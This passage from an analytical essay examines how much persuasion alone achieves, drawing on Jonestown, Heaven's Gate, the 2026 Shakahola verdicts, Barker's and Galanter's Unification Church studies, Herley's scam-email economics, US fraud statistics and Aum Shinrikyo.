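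The ACFE's figures on how long frauds last before detection support the view that exposure reliably limits fraud, as does the fact that neither fame nor lawyers saved Holmes. But two-thirds of corporate frauds apparently go undetected, which supports the view that we see only the persuaders who failed.

The second view is right about the numbers, but people who hold it tend to assume that swindlers who escape detection do so because they are more persuasive. The people who exposed Theranos had seen its test results, and Holmes could not have changed those by being more persuasive. She persuaded George Shultz to believe her over his own grandson, but that did not change what the inspectors found. A better persuader might have kept her employees loyal, but a working device, or letting fewer employees see the results, would probably have helped her more.

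The first view is right that a large fraud with many witnesses is unlikely to last, but if enough people attempt fraud, some will escape detection for years. If each fraud has a 50% chance of being exposed each year, a single swindler has only a 3% chance of lasting five years, but among 1,000 independent swindlers about 31 will last that long.

Exposure also tends to come late. By the time Carreyrou's article appeared, investors had paid Theranos hundreds of millions of dollars, and the company had spent much of it. Money spent on salaries and machines is much harder to recover than money paid out to other investors, as most of Madoff's was. The risk of exposure is therefore a serious obstacle for a persuader who needs trust to last for many years, but less of an obstacle for one who needs the money only once.

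## Whether obedience at Jonestown came from persuasion or force

Former insiders exposed Jim Jones in 1977, a year before the deaths at Jonestown, but his closest followers kept obeying him. He had been talking to some of them for over twenty years. He also had armed guards, so how much Jonestown shows about persuasion depends on what his followers would have done without the guards.

### How the Temple held its members

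Jones founded his church in Indianapolis in the mid-1950s. It was one of the few in the city where black and white people worshipped together, and it ran a free restaurant and homes for the elderly. Jones also staged healings, in which his helpers produced chicken offal and told the congregation it was tumours. Members could leave whenever they liked. Some came for the miracles and others because the church treated them better than the rest of Indianapolis did, so Jones offered real benefits along with the lies.

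In 1965 Jones moved to northern California with fewer than 150 followers, and in the early 1970s the Temple expanded to San Francisco and Los Angeles. It claimed as many as 20,000 members but probably had between 3,000 and 5,000. Moore, a scholar of religion who lost two sisters at Jonestown, writes that 80 to 90% of the Californian members were African American (Moore, 2013). The Temple helped poor people claim welfare and provided health services for old people.

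Jones took the phrase "revolutionary suicide" from Huey Newton, a leader of the Black Panthers, who meant that a revolutionary must accept the risk of being killed. Jones used it to mean actual suicide. Moore argues that talk of dying for the cause sounded reasonable to people who had lived through the political murders of the 1960s. If so, Jones had less persuading to do, because his listeners already believed much of what he needed them to believe.

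In California it became harder to leave. Many members gave the Temple their wages, and some gave it their houses, in return for room and board. Informers told Jones who was having doubts, and at long meetings the congregation shouted at offenders and watched other members beat them. Moore is more sympathetic to the Temple than most writers, but even she thinks the evidence of regular beatings and public humiliation "seems conclusive". The quotation comes from *Rebecca Moore* (Hausherr, 1998), a hostile internet post.

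The Temple had roughly 10 million dollars in assets when it collapsed, less than a thousandth of what Madoff's clients lost. But Jones had far more control over the people who gave him money than Madoff did.

A small crew had been clearing land in Guyana since 1974. Jones left for Guyana in the summer of 1977, when the magazine New West was about to publish former members' accounts of beatings, faked healings and lost property. Hundreds of followers joined him within months. The settlement was in thick jungle, several miles from the nearest airstrip, and its leaders kept the residents' passports and controlled the radio.

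By then the Temple was a high-control group, one that regulates its members' contacts, information, work and chances of leaving. Mohmand's *Reconstructing the Jonestown Narrative* describes Guyana's December 1978 inquest. Odell Rhodes, a teacher who survived, testified there that Jonestown's leaders made him work longer hours after he asked to leave. On Jones's instructions, security guards beat Tom Partak, who also wanted to go home.

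### The relatives and the congressman

In April 1978 the Concerned Relatives, a group of former members and relatives, published an accusation of human rights violations. The first item was a suicide threat in a Temple member's letter to Congress, which said the group would rather die than be "constantly harassed from one continent to the next". The Temple replied that its members would defend their community by dying if necessary. Deborah Layton Blakey, who had fled Jonestown, then said in a sworn statement that Jones had rehearsed a mass suicide there.

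Reports from former Theranos employees brought inspectors into the laboratory and helped close the company. At Jonestown, the accusations may have strengthened Jones, at least for a while. He had always told his followers that enemies wanted to destroy them, and he could now name his accusers as those enemies.

The accusations led Leo Ryan, a congressman from California, to visit Jonestown on 17 November with reporters and four of the relatives. ADST's *The Jonestown Massacre* (2012), an oral history by American diplomats, says that the visit went well at first, but the next day several residents asked Ryan to take them away. Fifteen people left with him. Eleven others had slipped into the jungle that morning, according to *Q042 Transcript of November 18 Project*, Howard, Whicker and colleagues' annotated transcript of the recording Jones made later that day.

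Few people left Jonestown with Congressman Ryan, even though he was there to escort them. None of the four relatives persuaded anyone in their families to come. But people had to ask to leave in front of Jones, and their family members might refuse to go. When one father tried to take his children, their mother screamed at him not to, and the whole family stayed and died. Rhodes and Stanley Clayton, a cook, had both got into trouble for saying they wanted to leave. Neither went with Ryan, yet both escaped that night when the killing started, so staying that afternoon was weak evidence that someone wanted to stay.

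### Votes and rehearsals

Jones had asked his followers about suicide long before Ryan arrived. In September 1977 he told the residents, then about 700, that they were under attack, and called a vote on revolutionary suicide. Two people voted for it, and he asked again the next day. Moore says the total rose to five, while Tim Carter, a survivor, says in the Jonestown Institute's *Murder or Suicide* that it rose only to three. Jones then told Guyana's deputy prime minister by radio that all but two of his people had voted to die rather than return to the United States.

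At a meeting on 16 February 1978, many residents suggested moving to Africa, but Jones announced that there was no alternative to suicide and ordered everyone to line up for a drink they believed was poison. Blakey described a drill of this kind, perhaps the same one, in which even the children drank and Jones's people told everyone who drank that they would be dead in 45 minutes.

A rehearsal of this sort lets a leader see who refuses. It also makes the real event harder to recognise. On the last day, Rhodes realised that the drink was poison only when a child convulsed in front of him.

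By the end of that summer, residents were saying on tape that they were ready to die. They may have changed their minds since the vote, or they may have learned what to say. Thom Bogue, a teenager, wrote for Jones that he would blow himself up along with an enemy. But he had tried to escape many times, and he left with Ryan.

Jones's own aides doubted that persuasion would be enough. Annie Moore, one of Rebecca Moore's sisters, wrote to him, "I never thought people would line up to be killed". She expected that a select group would have to kill the majority in secret. The other sister, Carolyn Layton, asked him how he would convince his son Stephan, or whether he would try. People did line up, but the sisters knew the residents well, and their doubts are some evidence that Jones had not yet won over most residents.

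### The last day

As Ryan was leaving on 18 November, a resident attacked him with a knife but did not injure him. Gunmen from Jonestown then followed his party to the airstrip and killed Ryan, three journalists and one of the departing residents. *The Last To Die* (Moore, 1985) concludes that Jones knew of the ambush in advance. Jones had also sent a follower, Larry Layton, to pose as a defector and bring down Ryan's plane.

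Jones gathered everyone in the central pavilion and turned on a tape recorder. The FBI later recovered the tape, which runs 44 minutes. It is a selective record, since Jones paused the machine at least 80 times, according to the annotated *1978 11 18 Death Tape Q042 Transcript* (1978). He probably knew outsiders would hear the recording.

Jones began by predicting that someone on the plane would shoot the pilot. He said soldiers would then parachute into Jonestown and butcher the children, so it would be kinder for everyone to die quietly first. He denied planning the shooting, then asked whether anyone disagreed.

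Christine Miller objected. She asked whether it was too late to go to Russia, which the Temple had discussed as a refuge, and proposed an airlift. Jones said Russia would not want them now, but promised to call and ask. Howard and colleagues found no evidence that anyone made the call. Miller argued that too few people had left to justify so many deaths, that where there was life there was hope, and that the babies deserved to live. When she said that everyone had a right to choose their own destiny, the crowd turned on her. One woman told her she must be scared to die. Jim McElvane, a Temple security chief, told her she was alive only because of Jones.

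Miller lost the argument partly because Jones controlled the information. She correctly doubted that the plane would go down, but she could not know that he had sent gunmen after it. He also let the crowd do most of the intimidating, while assuring her that he liked her and was listening. After several minutes she remarked that people were getting hostile, and she soon gave up.

The gunmen came back, and Jones announced that Ryan was dead. He called for the "medication" and promised it would not cause convulsions. The children died first. One of the first adults to die was a young mother whose husband had escaped that morning. She poisoned her baby and then herself. On the tape, as children scream, Maria Katsaris, another of Jones's aides, tells the crowd that the children are crying only because the drink is bitter. Jones scolds the adults for their hysterics and, well into the killing,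 asks for the vat "so the adults can begin".

Many people thank Jones on the tape, and the crowd applauds him repeatedly. One woman says these have been the happiest days of her life. But Jones also scolds the crowd often, which suggests that not everyone was at peace with the decision to die.

The guards around the pavilion carried guns and crossbows, according to a survivor in TIME's *Q&A*. Rhodes got past them by going with a nurse to fetch a stethoscope. Clayton told one guard he was ready to die, accepted a hug, said he wanted to say goodbye to some friends, and ran into the bushes.

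### Murder or suicide

WikiTree's *Peoples Temple, Jonestown Massacre* lists 909 deaths at Jonestown, five at the airstrip and four at the Temple's house in Georgetown, Guyana's capital, for a total of 918. Within two days, newspapers were calling the deaths a mass suicide. Moore says the term was never accurate, because about 300 of the dead were children who could not meaningfully choose to die.

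The physical evidence about the adults is poor. Leslie Mootoo, the Guyanese pathologist, looked at perhaps 200 bodies. In the first days he reported injection marks on anywhere from 70 to more than 180 of them, but Carter says Mootoo testified at the inquest to fewer than 20. Carter helped to identify the dead two days later and saw at least two dozen with abscesses, some on the neck, cheek or temple, where people don't usually inject themselves. But Clayton saw a nurse inject a baby, and some adults may have asked for an injection because they couldn't face drinking the poison. Mootoo's specimens disappeared after he gave them to an American official, so nobody can settle the number now.

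The Jonestown Institute, an archive at San Diego State University that Moore helps to direct, published a forum on the question in 2006. Carter argued there that about 90% of the dead were murder victims. Josef Dieckman, in the Institute's *Murder vs. Suicide*, went further and put the number of genuine suicides at only about 75 of the 913 dead. Moore, by contrast, thinks that the parents killed their children without murdering them, because they believed they were saving the children from something worse. She compares them with the Jews at Masada who killed their families before the Roman army arrived. Moore openly says that her sisters helped to plan the deaths, and this may make her kinder to the planners.

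The Institute's *Was It Murder or Suicide* quotes the sociologist John R. Hall, who takes a middle position. He thinks the presence of guards shows "at least implicit coercion", but points out that the guards later took the poison themselves and that nobody rushed forward to tip over the vat. In the Institute's *The Sacrament of Suicide*, Moore replies that the vat may have arrived only after the children, whom the parents most wanted to save, were already dead.

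A death at Jonestown could be both murder and the result of persuasion alone. Carter counts people as murdered if they drank the poison because they believed Jones's lies about the soldiers. That is reasonable, since a man who tricks someone into drinking poison is responsible for the death. But Jones still used only persuasion on these people, because he was falsely warning them about what the soldiers would do, not threatening to send soldiers himself.

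### How much persuasion explains

Dieckman's figures become more useful if one sorts them by why people died and leaves aside who was to blame.

| Dieckman's groups | People | Did they die through persuasion alone? |
|---|---:|---|
| Aged 17 or under | 279 | No, except perhaps some teenagers |
| Aged 65 or over | 162 | Some did |
| Other adults who believed Jones's warnings | 236 | Yes, if the warnings would have been enough without the guards |
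| Other adults injected with poison | 82 | Probably not |
| Other adults who feared punishment, expected another test or had lost their children | About 79 | Mostly not |
| Adults who died for the cause | About 75 | Yes |

The third and last groups add up to 311 people, about half of the 634 adults. Only the ages in this table come from records. Dieckman assumed that half of the younger adults believed Jones, and he got the 82 by applying Mootoo's highly uncertain injection rate to the rest. He also treated everyone over 65 as helpless. Some were bedridden, but several of the people who thank Jones on the tape sound elderly.

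Carter's best evidence for a much lower figure is that about 300 full-time members were not at Jonestown that day, and by his count only two of them killed themselves. One was Sharon Amos, who killed her children and then herself at the house in Georgetown. Jones's sons were also in Georgetown, and they refused his order to die. The absent members had heard the same sermons for years, so if persuasion had been enough at Jonestown, more of them would probably have obeyed.

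However, the guards were only one difference between Jonestown and the members elsewhere. The members elsewhere had not spent the evening listening to Jones in a crowd that applauded him, and they had not just watched the children die. The survivor in TIME says that by killing the children first, Jones left their parents with nothing to live for. The first mothers who came forward were largely persuaded. Parents further back in the line might have resisted until their children were dead. Persuasion does not explain their obedience, because Jones had changed their situation by killing someone they loved.

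A reasonable guess is that a third to a half of the adults, or roughly 200 to 300 people, would have drunk the poison with no guards present. The guards, nurses and aides make up a good part of that number. Nobody could easily have forced the last armed men to drink, and they were among the people best able to leave. The 1977 vote and the members who survived elsewhere are reasons not to guess higher, and someone who gave them more weight could defend a figure well below 200.

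On this estimate, persuasion alone explains between a fifth and a third of the deaths at Jonestown, but its indirect effect was larger. Jones was sick by then, slurring his words on the tape, and couldn't have held 900 people in a pavilion by himself, but he had persuaded others to hold them there. A persuader who wins over a few dozen armed followers can get hundreds more people to obey without convincing them, so counting only the true believers greatly understates the danger.

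### Heaven's Gate

Marshall Applewhite needed no guards to get 38 followers to kill themselves with him in a rented house near San Diego in March 1997. He led Heaven's Gate, an American group whose members believed they could leave their bodies and board a spacecraft following the comet Hale-Bopp. They died in three groups over about three days, and the later groups tidied up after the earlier ones. All were adults, and they recorded cheerful farewell videos beforehand.

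Members had been free to leave, and many did over the years, including one man only weeks before the deaths. At least two former members later killed themselves in the hope of joining the others, which is strong evidence that members' beliefs did not depend on their being watched. Very few Temple members outside Jonestown did anything similar.

Even so, Heaven's Gate was a high-control group in most respects. Members gave up sex, their names and their families, and several of the men, including Applewhite, had themselves castrated. They lived together and checked one another's behaviour. They were free to leave, but a person who has lived this way for twenty years has little to go back to. Still, Applewhite did not threaten his followers, and they gave up their lives. His case supports a lower bound of 38 deaths by persuasion alone, for a leader with about two decades and followers who had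 already shown that they would stay.

### Shakahola

Kenyan courts have recently had to separate persuasion from force in a case with nearly half as many deaths as Jonestown. Paul Mackenzie, a former taxi driver, founded the Good News International Church in 2003. He later moved followers to Shakahola forest, near the coast, and told them to fast to death in order to meet Jesus. Police began digging up graves there in 2023 and have found more than 400 bodies.

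On 19 October 2026 the High Court in Mombasa found Mackenzie and 28 co-defendants guilty of murdering 191 people, all but one of them children. Eight of the children died from direct violence such as strangling, and the other 183 victims starved, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Kenya tuyên án 200 năm tù thủ lĩnh giáo phái*. Pulse Kenya's *Shakahola Massacre Ruling* reports that Justice Diana Kavedza rejected the defence that the children had fasted voluntarily. She found that Mackenzie's network first influenced the followers, then directed them to move, and ordered them to fast only after they had arrived. Guards beat people who tried to eat or flee, according to Okezone's *Pendeta Pimpinan Sekte Kelaparan Kenya Didakwa Atas 190 Pembunuhan* (2026). *Doomsday Preacher* (2026) reports that armed guards stood at the edge of the settlement, and that the judge compared Mackenzie's methods with Jones's.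 She sentenced Mackenzie to 200 years in prison.

On 27 November, a second court convicted Mackenzie of the manslaughter of 123 more followers, all of them adults according to allAfrica's *Kenyan Starvation Cult Leader Convicted Over Further 123 Deaths* (2026). It acquitted him over another 115 deaths, the figure given in Kenyan Digest's *Mombasa Court Convicts Paul Mackenzie of Manslaughter for 123 Deaths* (2026). Prosecutors say the court found that he had "systematically persuaded" his followers to fast until they died. Freedom Bunker's *Children First, Then Women, Then Men* (2026) reports that the court convicted ten of his co-defendants as parties to a suicide pact. Mackenzie denies forcing anyone to fast, and one of his lawyers has said he will appeal.

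The courts thus treated nearly all the murder victims as unable to choose, and at least some of the adults as having agreed to die. The evidence suggests something similar about Jonestown. It is still unclear how many of the adults would have carried on without the guards.

Starving to death is a harder test of persuasion than drinking cyanide, which requires someone to be willing for only a minute. A person who starves has to keep refusing food for weeks, with hunger giving him repeated reasons to reconsider. If adults starved themselves freely, Mackenzie had persuaded them very deeply. But the beatings suggest that some followers did reconsider, and that he could not rely on talk to stop them.

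### Whether larger groups need more force

| Group | Deaths | Wider following | Force |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Heaven's Gate | 39 | About 200 at its peak in the 1970s | None known |
| Jonestown | 909 in the settlement | 3,000 to 5,000 at the Temple's peak | Beatings, armed guards and probably some forced injections |
| Shakahola | More than 400 | Thousands, according to HeadTopics' *Kenyan court finds Paul Mackenzie guilty of 123 manslaughter deaths* | Beatings and armed guards, according to the High Court |

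In all three cases, the people who died were a small part of everyone who had ever followed the leader. The smallest group was the only one in which the deaths involved no force. Group size could plausibly matter for two reasons.

A larger group is more likely to contain somebody who refuses. Suppose that each follower independently has a 1% chance of refusing to die. Among 38 followers, the chance that nobody refuses is 68%. Among 900, it is about 0.01%, and the expected number of refusals is nine. The followers in the larger group are just as devoted, but their leader has to either let some people go, as Applewhite did, or stop them. Letting them go is risky if they will tell the police or shake everyone else's confidence.

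The other reason is that a leader's time is limited. If Applewhite had divided sixteen hours a day equally among his 38 followers, each would have had about 25 minutes. Jones could have given each of 900 people about one minute. He made up for this with loudspeakers, long meetings and aides who relayed his words, but none of these was a very good way to answer one person's private doubts. Large groups also tend to contain more people who are there for a spouse or a parent. Jonestown and Shakahola had many children, while Heaven's Gate had none.

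Three cases can't establish a general rule, particularly when all three are famous because so many people died. A group of 500 whose members all ignored an order to die might never have made the news. Some small groups also use a great deal of violence, so the leader of a small group doesn't necessarily rely on persuasion. Jones and Mackenzie might have got many of the same deaths without guards, but neither tried, so we can't know. The cases do suggest that the most extreme obedience on record from persuasion alone involves dozens of people, or a few hundred on a generous reading of Jonestown. Most of those people had spent years with the leader before he asked them to die.

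## What share of people can be won, and for how long

Jonestown and Heaven's Gate became famous because of the people who obeyed. To judge how persuasive their leaders were, we also need to know how many people heard the same message and walked away, but hardly anyone counted them. The best counts come from two researchers who studied the Unification Church's recruiting around 1980.

### The Unification Church's workshops

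Followers of Sun Myung Moon, the Korean who founded the Unification Church, believed he was the Messiah. Outsiders called them Moonies. Well-educated young people gave up their careers, spent long hours on the street handing out tracts and selling flowers, and were willing to marry strangers. Many newspapers and parents concluded that the church had brainwashed them.

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, wanted to know how such people came to join. A member had suggested the study, but she spent about two years securing her conditions for it, which included independent funding and a list of all British members so that she could select interviewees at random. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She published the results in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984).

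The church invited possible recruits to a residential workshop, usually for a weekend. According to The Spectator's review of the book (1984), members never left a guest alone and constantly complimented him. Someone in Liverpool told Barker that she had a beautiful nose.

In 1979 Barker tracked more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a workshop in the London area. She recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011) that 90% of them did not join, and that most of those who did left within two years without anyone's help. The Spectator reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

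When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, the head of an organisation opposed to the church protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, because so many recruits left. If 60% of recruits leave within two years, and the rest keep leaving at the same rate, only 1% remain after ten years. The rate of leaving probably slows, because the people with the most doubts tend to go first. But even being raised in the church does not seem to have made belief permanent, since Barker later found that a large majority of the first generation born to members had left.

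The 10% who joined were a share only of those who had already agreed to give up a weekend. Nobody knows how many people the members approached on the street. If, as an illustrative guess, one in 100 of the people approached had agreed to attend a workshop, one in 1,000 would have joined and one in 2,500 would still have been a full-time member two years later. Moon's fame did not help him much with the general public. In *The Unification Church*, Barker cites a survey from the late 1970s that asked just over 1,000 Americans born between 1940 and 1952 about 155 well-known names. Only 3% had not heard of Moon, but only 1% admitted to admiring him.

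### Why some believers did not join

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found a similar share of joiners in the United States. In *Psychological Induction into the Large-Group* (1980), he followed 104 people (Barker's figure) through a 21-day sequence of Unification Church workshops and gave them psychological tests. After the first two days 71% dropped out, and 9% eventually joined.

The people who left after two days felt less attached to the group and accepted less of its creed than those who stayed longer. But the people who joined believed no more of the creed, and felt no closer to the group, than those who stayed past the first weekend and then dropped out. Galanter found that the joiners had weaker ties to people outside the church than these later dropouts did.

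This suggests that belief was not enough to make people stay. Among those who agreed with the lectures, people with a partner or close family outside the group may have been more likely to leave. That would help explain why high-control groups work so hard to cut members off from their relatives. But 9% of 104 is only about nine people, and Galanter compared them with about 21 late dropouts, so he could easily have missed a modest difference in belief.

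The small sample also means the close match with Barker's 10% is partly luck, since nine joiners out of 104 are compatible with a true share of about 5% to 16%. Both researchers studied the same church, so their agreement doesn't show how many of the same guests a better or different persuader would have won over.

### The dispute over brainwashing

From the mid-1970s, organisations opposed to new religions told parents that cults used techniques that were almost impossible to resist or reverse. Some parents paid "deprogrammers", in some cases tens of thousands of dollars or pounds, to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they gave up their beliefs. Several core members of FAIR, one such British organisation, were involved in illegal deprogramming, and in 1987 a court convicted one of its committee members of kidnapping and injuring a 32-year-old Scientologist. The Moonies said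 that they had joined of their own free will and without pressure from anyone.

Barker doubted both accounts, and her figures rule out the stronger claims about brainwashing. The technique failed with nine guests out of ten, and most of the others left within two years, so it was "neither irresistible nor irreversible", as she puts it. In response, FAIR accused her of being a cult apologist. The figures also suggested that deprogramming was a poor choice for parents. Most converts would have left anyway, whereas those whom deprogrammers kidnapped often went back to the movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents.

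But the figures don't rule out that a workshop might overwhelm a few susceptible guests while leaving the rest unmoved, just as peanuts can kill someone who is allergic but are harmless to most people. One could test this by inviting 2,000 willing people, turning half of them away at random, and checking later how many in each half had joined this church or something like it. Neither Barker nor Galanter could do that, so we don't know how many of the joiners were looking for a group and would soon have found another.

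Critics of the church can also argue that 4% is a high figure. One in 25 guests ended up working for the church full-time, which is a lot for a weekend of lectures and compliments. Someone who wants only a few dozen devoted followers would be happy with that rate, even though most guests went home.

Some scholars who still talk about brainwashing think it explains why members stay rather than why they join. A member who has given up his job, savings and friends has a lot to lose by leaving, even if he no longer believes. Barker's figures are evidence against this for new recruits, since most of them left on their own. They are weaker evidence about people who have been in a group for twenty years, like many of those who died at Heaven's Gate. Those people had stayed while many others left, so their obedience partly reflects years of selection.

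The Spectator's reviewer noticed that the question of whether the joiners "really" chose to join turns into the problem of free will and determinism, which a survey is unlikely to solve. The question matters less here, because how much someone can extract by persuasion depends on how many people say yes and how long they stay.

### Why a swindler might want to sound implausible

Most people also refuse swindlers, roughly as Mercier's theory of vigilant listeners would predict. A swindler loses nothing when people refuse at once, but someone who writes back for three weeks and then refuses has wasted a good deal of his time. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used this fact to explain why swindlers still say they are from Nigeria when many people know that emails about a stranded Nigerian fortune are a fraud.

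Herley treats the swindler as someone sorting people into those who will eventually pay and those who won't. The swindler can't see which group a person belongs to, so he sends a message that makes people sort themselves. In a passage quoted by HardOCP News, Herley says people will ignore an absurd email if they have seen the story before, look it up, or ask a sensible relative. These are also the people most likely to back out later, so the few who reply are worth the swindler's time.

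Suppose a swindler emails 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 could be brought to pay him 2,000 dollars each. He doesn't know who they are. He can choose between two emails:

- A plausible email gets 20,000 replies, including all 100 people who would pay.
- An absurd email gets 500 replies, including 60 people who would pay.

If the scammer answers everyone, the plausible email brings in $200,000 and the absurd one $120,000. His profit depends on how much time and wages each reply takes.

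| Cost per reply | Profit from the plausible email | Profit from the absurd email |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $20 | −$200,000 | $110,000 |
| $10 | $0 | $115,000 |
| $4 | $120,000 | $118,000 |
| $1 | $180,000 | $119,500 |

If each reply costs the fraudster 20 dollars to handle, the plausible email ruins him, because 19,900 of the people who answer will never pay. At 1 dollar a reply, the plausible email is clearly more profitable than the other one, and at about 4.10 dollars the two are equally profitable.

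The general rule is that a person is worth pursuing if

chance of paying × sum paid > cost of the conversation.

If a victim would pay 2,000 dollars and pursuing each person costs 20, the swindler should pursue only people with more than a 1% chance of paying. If the cost falls to 1 dollar, a chance of one in 2,000 is enough. The plausible email brings him 19,500 extra replies, but only 40 of them, about 0.2%, come from people who would pay. He can't afford to look for those 40 until conversation becomes cheaper, which is one reason AI matters to fraud.

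Cheaper conversation has not made anyone more gullible in this example. All 100 people would have paid from the start if someone had talked to them for long enough, and nobody else would pay even if conversation were free. To get more than 200,000 dollars, the swindler would have to persuade someone who would otherwise have refused, or get more money from those who pay.

Herley's argument explains why an absurd email can be profitable, but it doesn't prove that swindlers make their emails absurd deliberately. Some may just be copying an old letter that still works. The model also fits a more recent kind of fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes cryptocurrency investment scams that begin with an ordinary text message or a conversation on a dating app. The swindlers then spend a long time on each victim. This is profitable because the sums are much larger, and probably also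 because many of the people writing the messages are trafficking victims whom criminal gangs in Southeast Asia force to work.

### What investment and romance scams take

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 72,984 complaints about investment fraud in 2025, with losses of $8.65 billion. Cryptocurrency investment scams accounted for $7.2 billion in losses. The center also received 23,159 complaints about "confidence/romance" fraud, with losses of $929 million. That category covers fraudsters who pose as lovers, friends or relatives.

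The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, combines its own fraud reports with those from the FBI and other organisations. In *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC puts reported fraud losses for 2025 at $15.9 billion, including more than $7.9 billion from investment scams. Its review of imposter scams (2026) says losses to romance scams rose 22% to "$1.48 million". This must mean billion, because Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* reports more than $1.16 billion for the first nine months alone.

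Adding the two agencies' figures together would count some complaints twice. The agencies also classify complaints differently. The FBI's figure is higher than the FTC's for investment fraud, even though the FTC's database includes FBI complaints, but lower for romance fraud. Part of the reason is that a swindler often courts someone for months and then offers to help her invest. The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so it must count her loss as either romance or investment fraud.

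A more serious problem is that most victims never complain. The FTC cites a study in which 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, uses a 2017 federal survey in which 14% of victims reported the fraud. The first rate implies about 21 victims for every one who complains, and the second about seven. Multiplying the reported losses by these numbers could overstate the total, because someone who has lost a house may be more likely to call the FBI than someone who has lost 50 dollars. IBTimes UK's *Older Americans Report $3B Lost to Fraud in 2025* reports that the FTC estimates the true cost to Americans aged 60 and over at between 13.3 and 119.5 billion dollars.

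Victims can also overstate their losses by reporting the balance shown in a fake trading account instead of what they paid in, and the agencies can't always catch this.

Even so, these figures give a better lower bound than Charles Ponzi's first 90 days, because the typical romance or cryptocurrency swindler has no firm, famous friends or reputation, and often never meets his victim. He mostly shows her fake profits instead of paying out money. Such swindlers took billions of dollars from Americans in a single year, largely by talking. But that is the total for an industry of many people, so it doesn't show how much one gifted persuader could take.

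### How many people say no to a scam

Complaint data capture successful frauds much better than failed ones, because most people delete a fraudulent message without telling anyone. In Australia, the National Anti-Scam Centre received 200,675 scam reports in 2025, of which 28,202, or 14%, involved a financial loss. In the United States, the FTC puts the corresponding share at 27% for 2023 and 38% for 2024. Americans are unlikely to have become so much more gullible in one year, and the share depends heavily on who bothers to report.

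A congressional report gives a better, though rough, estimate of how many people are targeted. According to FindKnowDo's summary, *House Committee Report Calls Fraud Scams a National Crisis*, criminals targeted nearly 75% of Americans with some kind of online scam, and about 15 million people fell victim in 2025. If both figures cover the same year, about 6% of the people targeted fell victim. The success rate of a single message may well be below one in 1,000, because the same person can be targeted many times. For example, someone who received 100 independent attempts in the year, each with a 0.06% chance of success, would have about a 6% chance of falling for at least one.

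### Finding susceptible people or changing minds

Much of a swindler's success comes from reaching the right people, which social media advertising makes easier. The FTC says swindlers can buy ads there and target people by age, interests or shopping habits, as an honest business would. Nearly 30% of the people who reported losing money to a scam in 2025 said it started on social media.

But finding the right people does not explain how much they give. NordVPN's *The cost of heartbreak* (2026), which uses FTC data, reports that 33,914 people lost money to romance scams in the first nine months of 2025. They lost $1.162 billion in total, an average of about $34,000 each, but the median loss was about $2,050, so a small number of people must have lost a great deal. IBTimes UK reports that among Americans aged 60 and over who reported a loss, the 6% who had lost $100,000 or more accounted for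 70% of the money.

Hardly anybody is willing to send 100,000 dollars to a stranger on the first day, so swindlers build up to it. The FBI says they befriend the victim, introduce her to supposed experts, and show her profits on a fake platform. Then they offer her loans so that she can invest more, and when she tries to withdraw her money, they charge her taxes and fees. By the end she believes things she would have dismissed at the start. According to National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Report on Older-Adult Consumer Fraud*, the FBI contacted 10,143 victims of such scams between July 2025 and June 2026, and 77% of them had not realised they were being cheated.

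These swindlers succeeded partly because their victims were already unusually trusting. How trusting people already are probably determines most of who gives anything, while persuasion has much more influence on how much they give. A woman who is open to a new friend still has to be persuaded to believe in a trading platform that doesn't exist. The Moonies likewise had to be open to a weekend workshop before anyone could talk them into marrying a stranger. Only an experiment that gave similar people to better and worse swindlers could show how much the swindler's skill adds.

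Susceptibility also changes over time, and the weak outside ties of Galanter's joiners may have been temporary. If 1% of people, drawn at random each year, were susceptible, about 26% would be susceptible at least once in 30 years. A persuader could then eventually reach many more people than would say yes today. If the same 1% were susceptible every year, he could never reach more than that 1%, however long he waited. We can't tell from Barker's and Galanter's figures which is closer to the truth, because neither of them gave the people who refused a second invitation ten years later.

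Persuasion of this kind can also be undone fairly quickly. The Justice Department estimates that the FBI's warnings saved victims about $646 million, or roughly $64,000 for each person warned. The estimate has to assume what they would have paid otherwise, but if it is even half right, an FBI warning often undid what a swindler had spent months building. Warnings did much less for Jones's followers, who lived with him and could not easily hear from anyone else. A swindler who works by text message lacks that control, but he needs his victim to believe him only until the money arrives.

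## Whether money and followers turn into power

A swindler can disappear once he has the money, but a persuader who wants power needs lasting obedience from people he has never talked to, who have votes, courts and police of their own. Madoff never sought that kind of power. Jim Jones lent campaign volunteers to San Francisco politicians and became chairman of the city's housing authority, but he soon left for Guyana. Other groups did try to turn money or devotion into control over outsiders, and some started with a great deal of both.

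### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s that grew into the religious group Aum Shinrikyo. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that it had about 4,000 members in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. *The Anti-Semitism of Japan's Aum Shinrikyo*, from ICT, an Israeli counter-terrorism institute, reports estimates of Aum's assets between 300 million and one billion dollars. The money came from new members' savings, tax-exempt businesses that members staffed, and fraud and extortion. Aum also recruited scientists and graduate students in physics, chemistry, biology, medicine and engineering. Jones had roughly 10 million dollars, so Asahara was much better placed to do something ambitious.

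Asahara first tried to win power legally. Aum ran candidates for the Japanese parliament in February 1990 and spent millions of dollars on the campaign, but received very few votes. The press mocked the candidates and all of them lost, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Asahara blamed a conspiracy, and that April he declared that mass destruction was needed to purify the world.

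The election shows that deep devotion helps little when everyone has one vote. A member who would give Asahara his house had the same vote as a neighbour who slightly preferred another party. Aum needed mild approval from far more people than the few thousand who were devoted to it.

Aum then turned to weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) interviewed and corresponded with former Aum leaders, some of them on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, summarises its findings on biological weapons.

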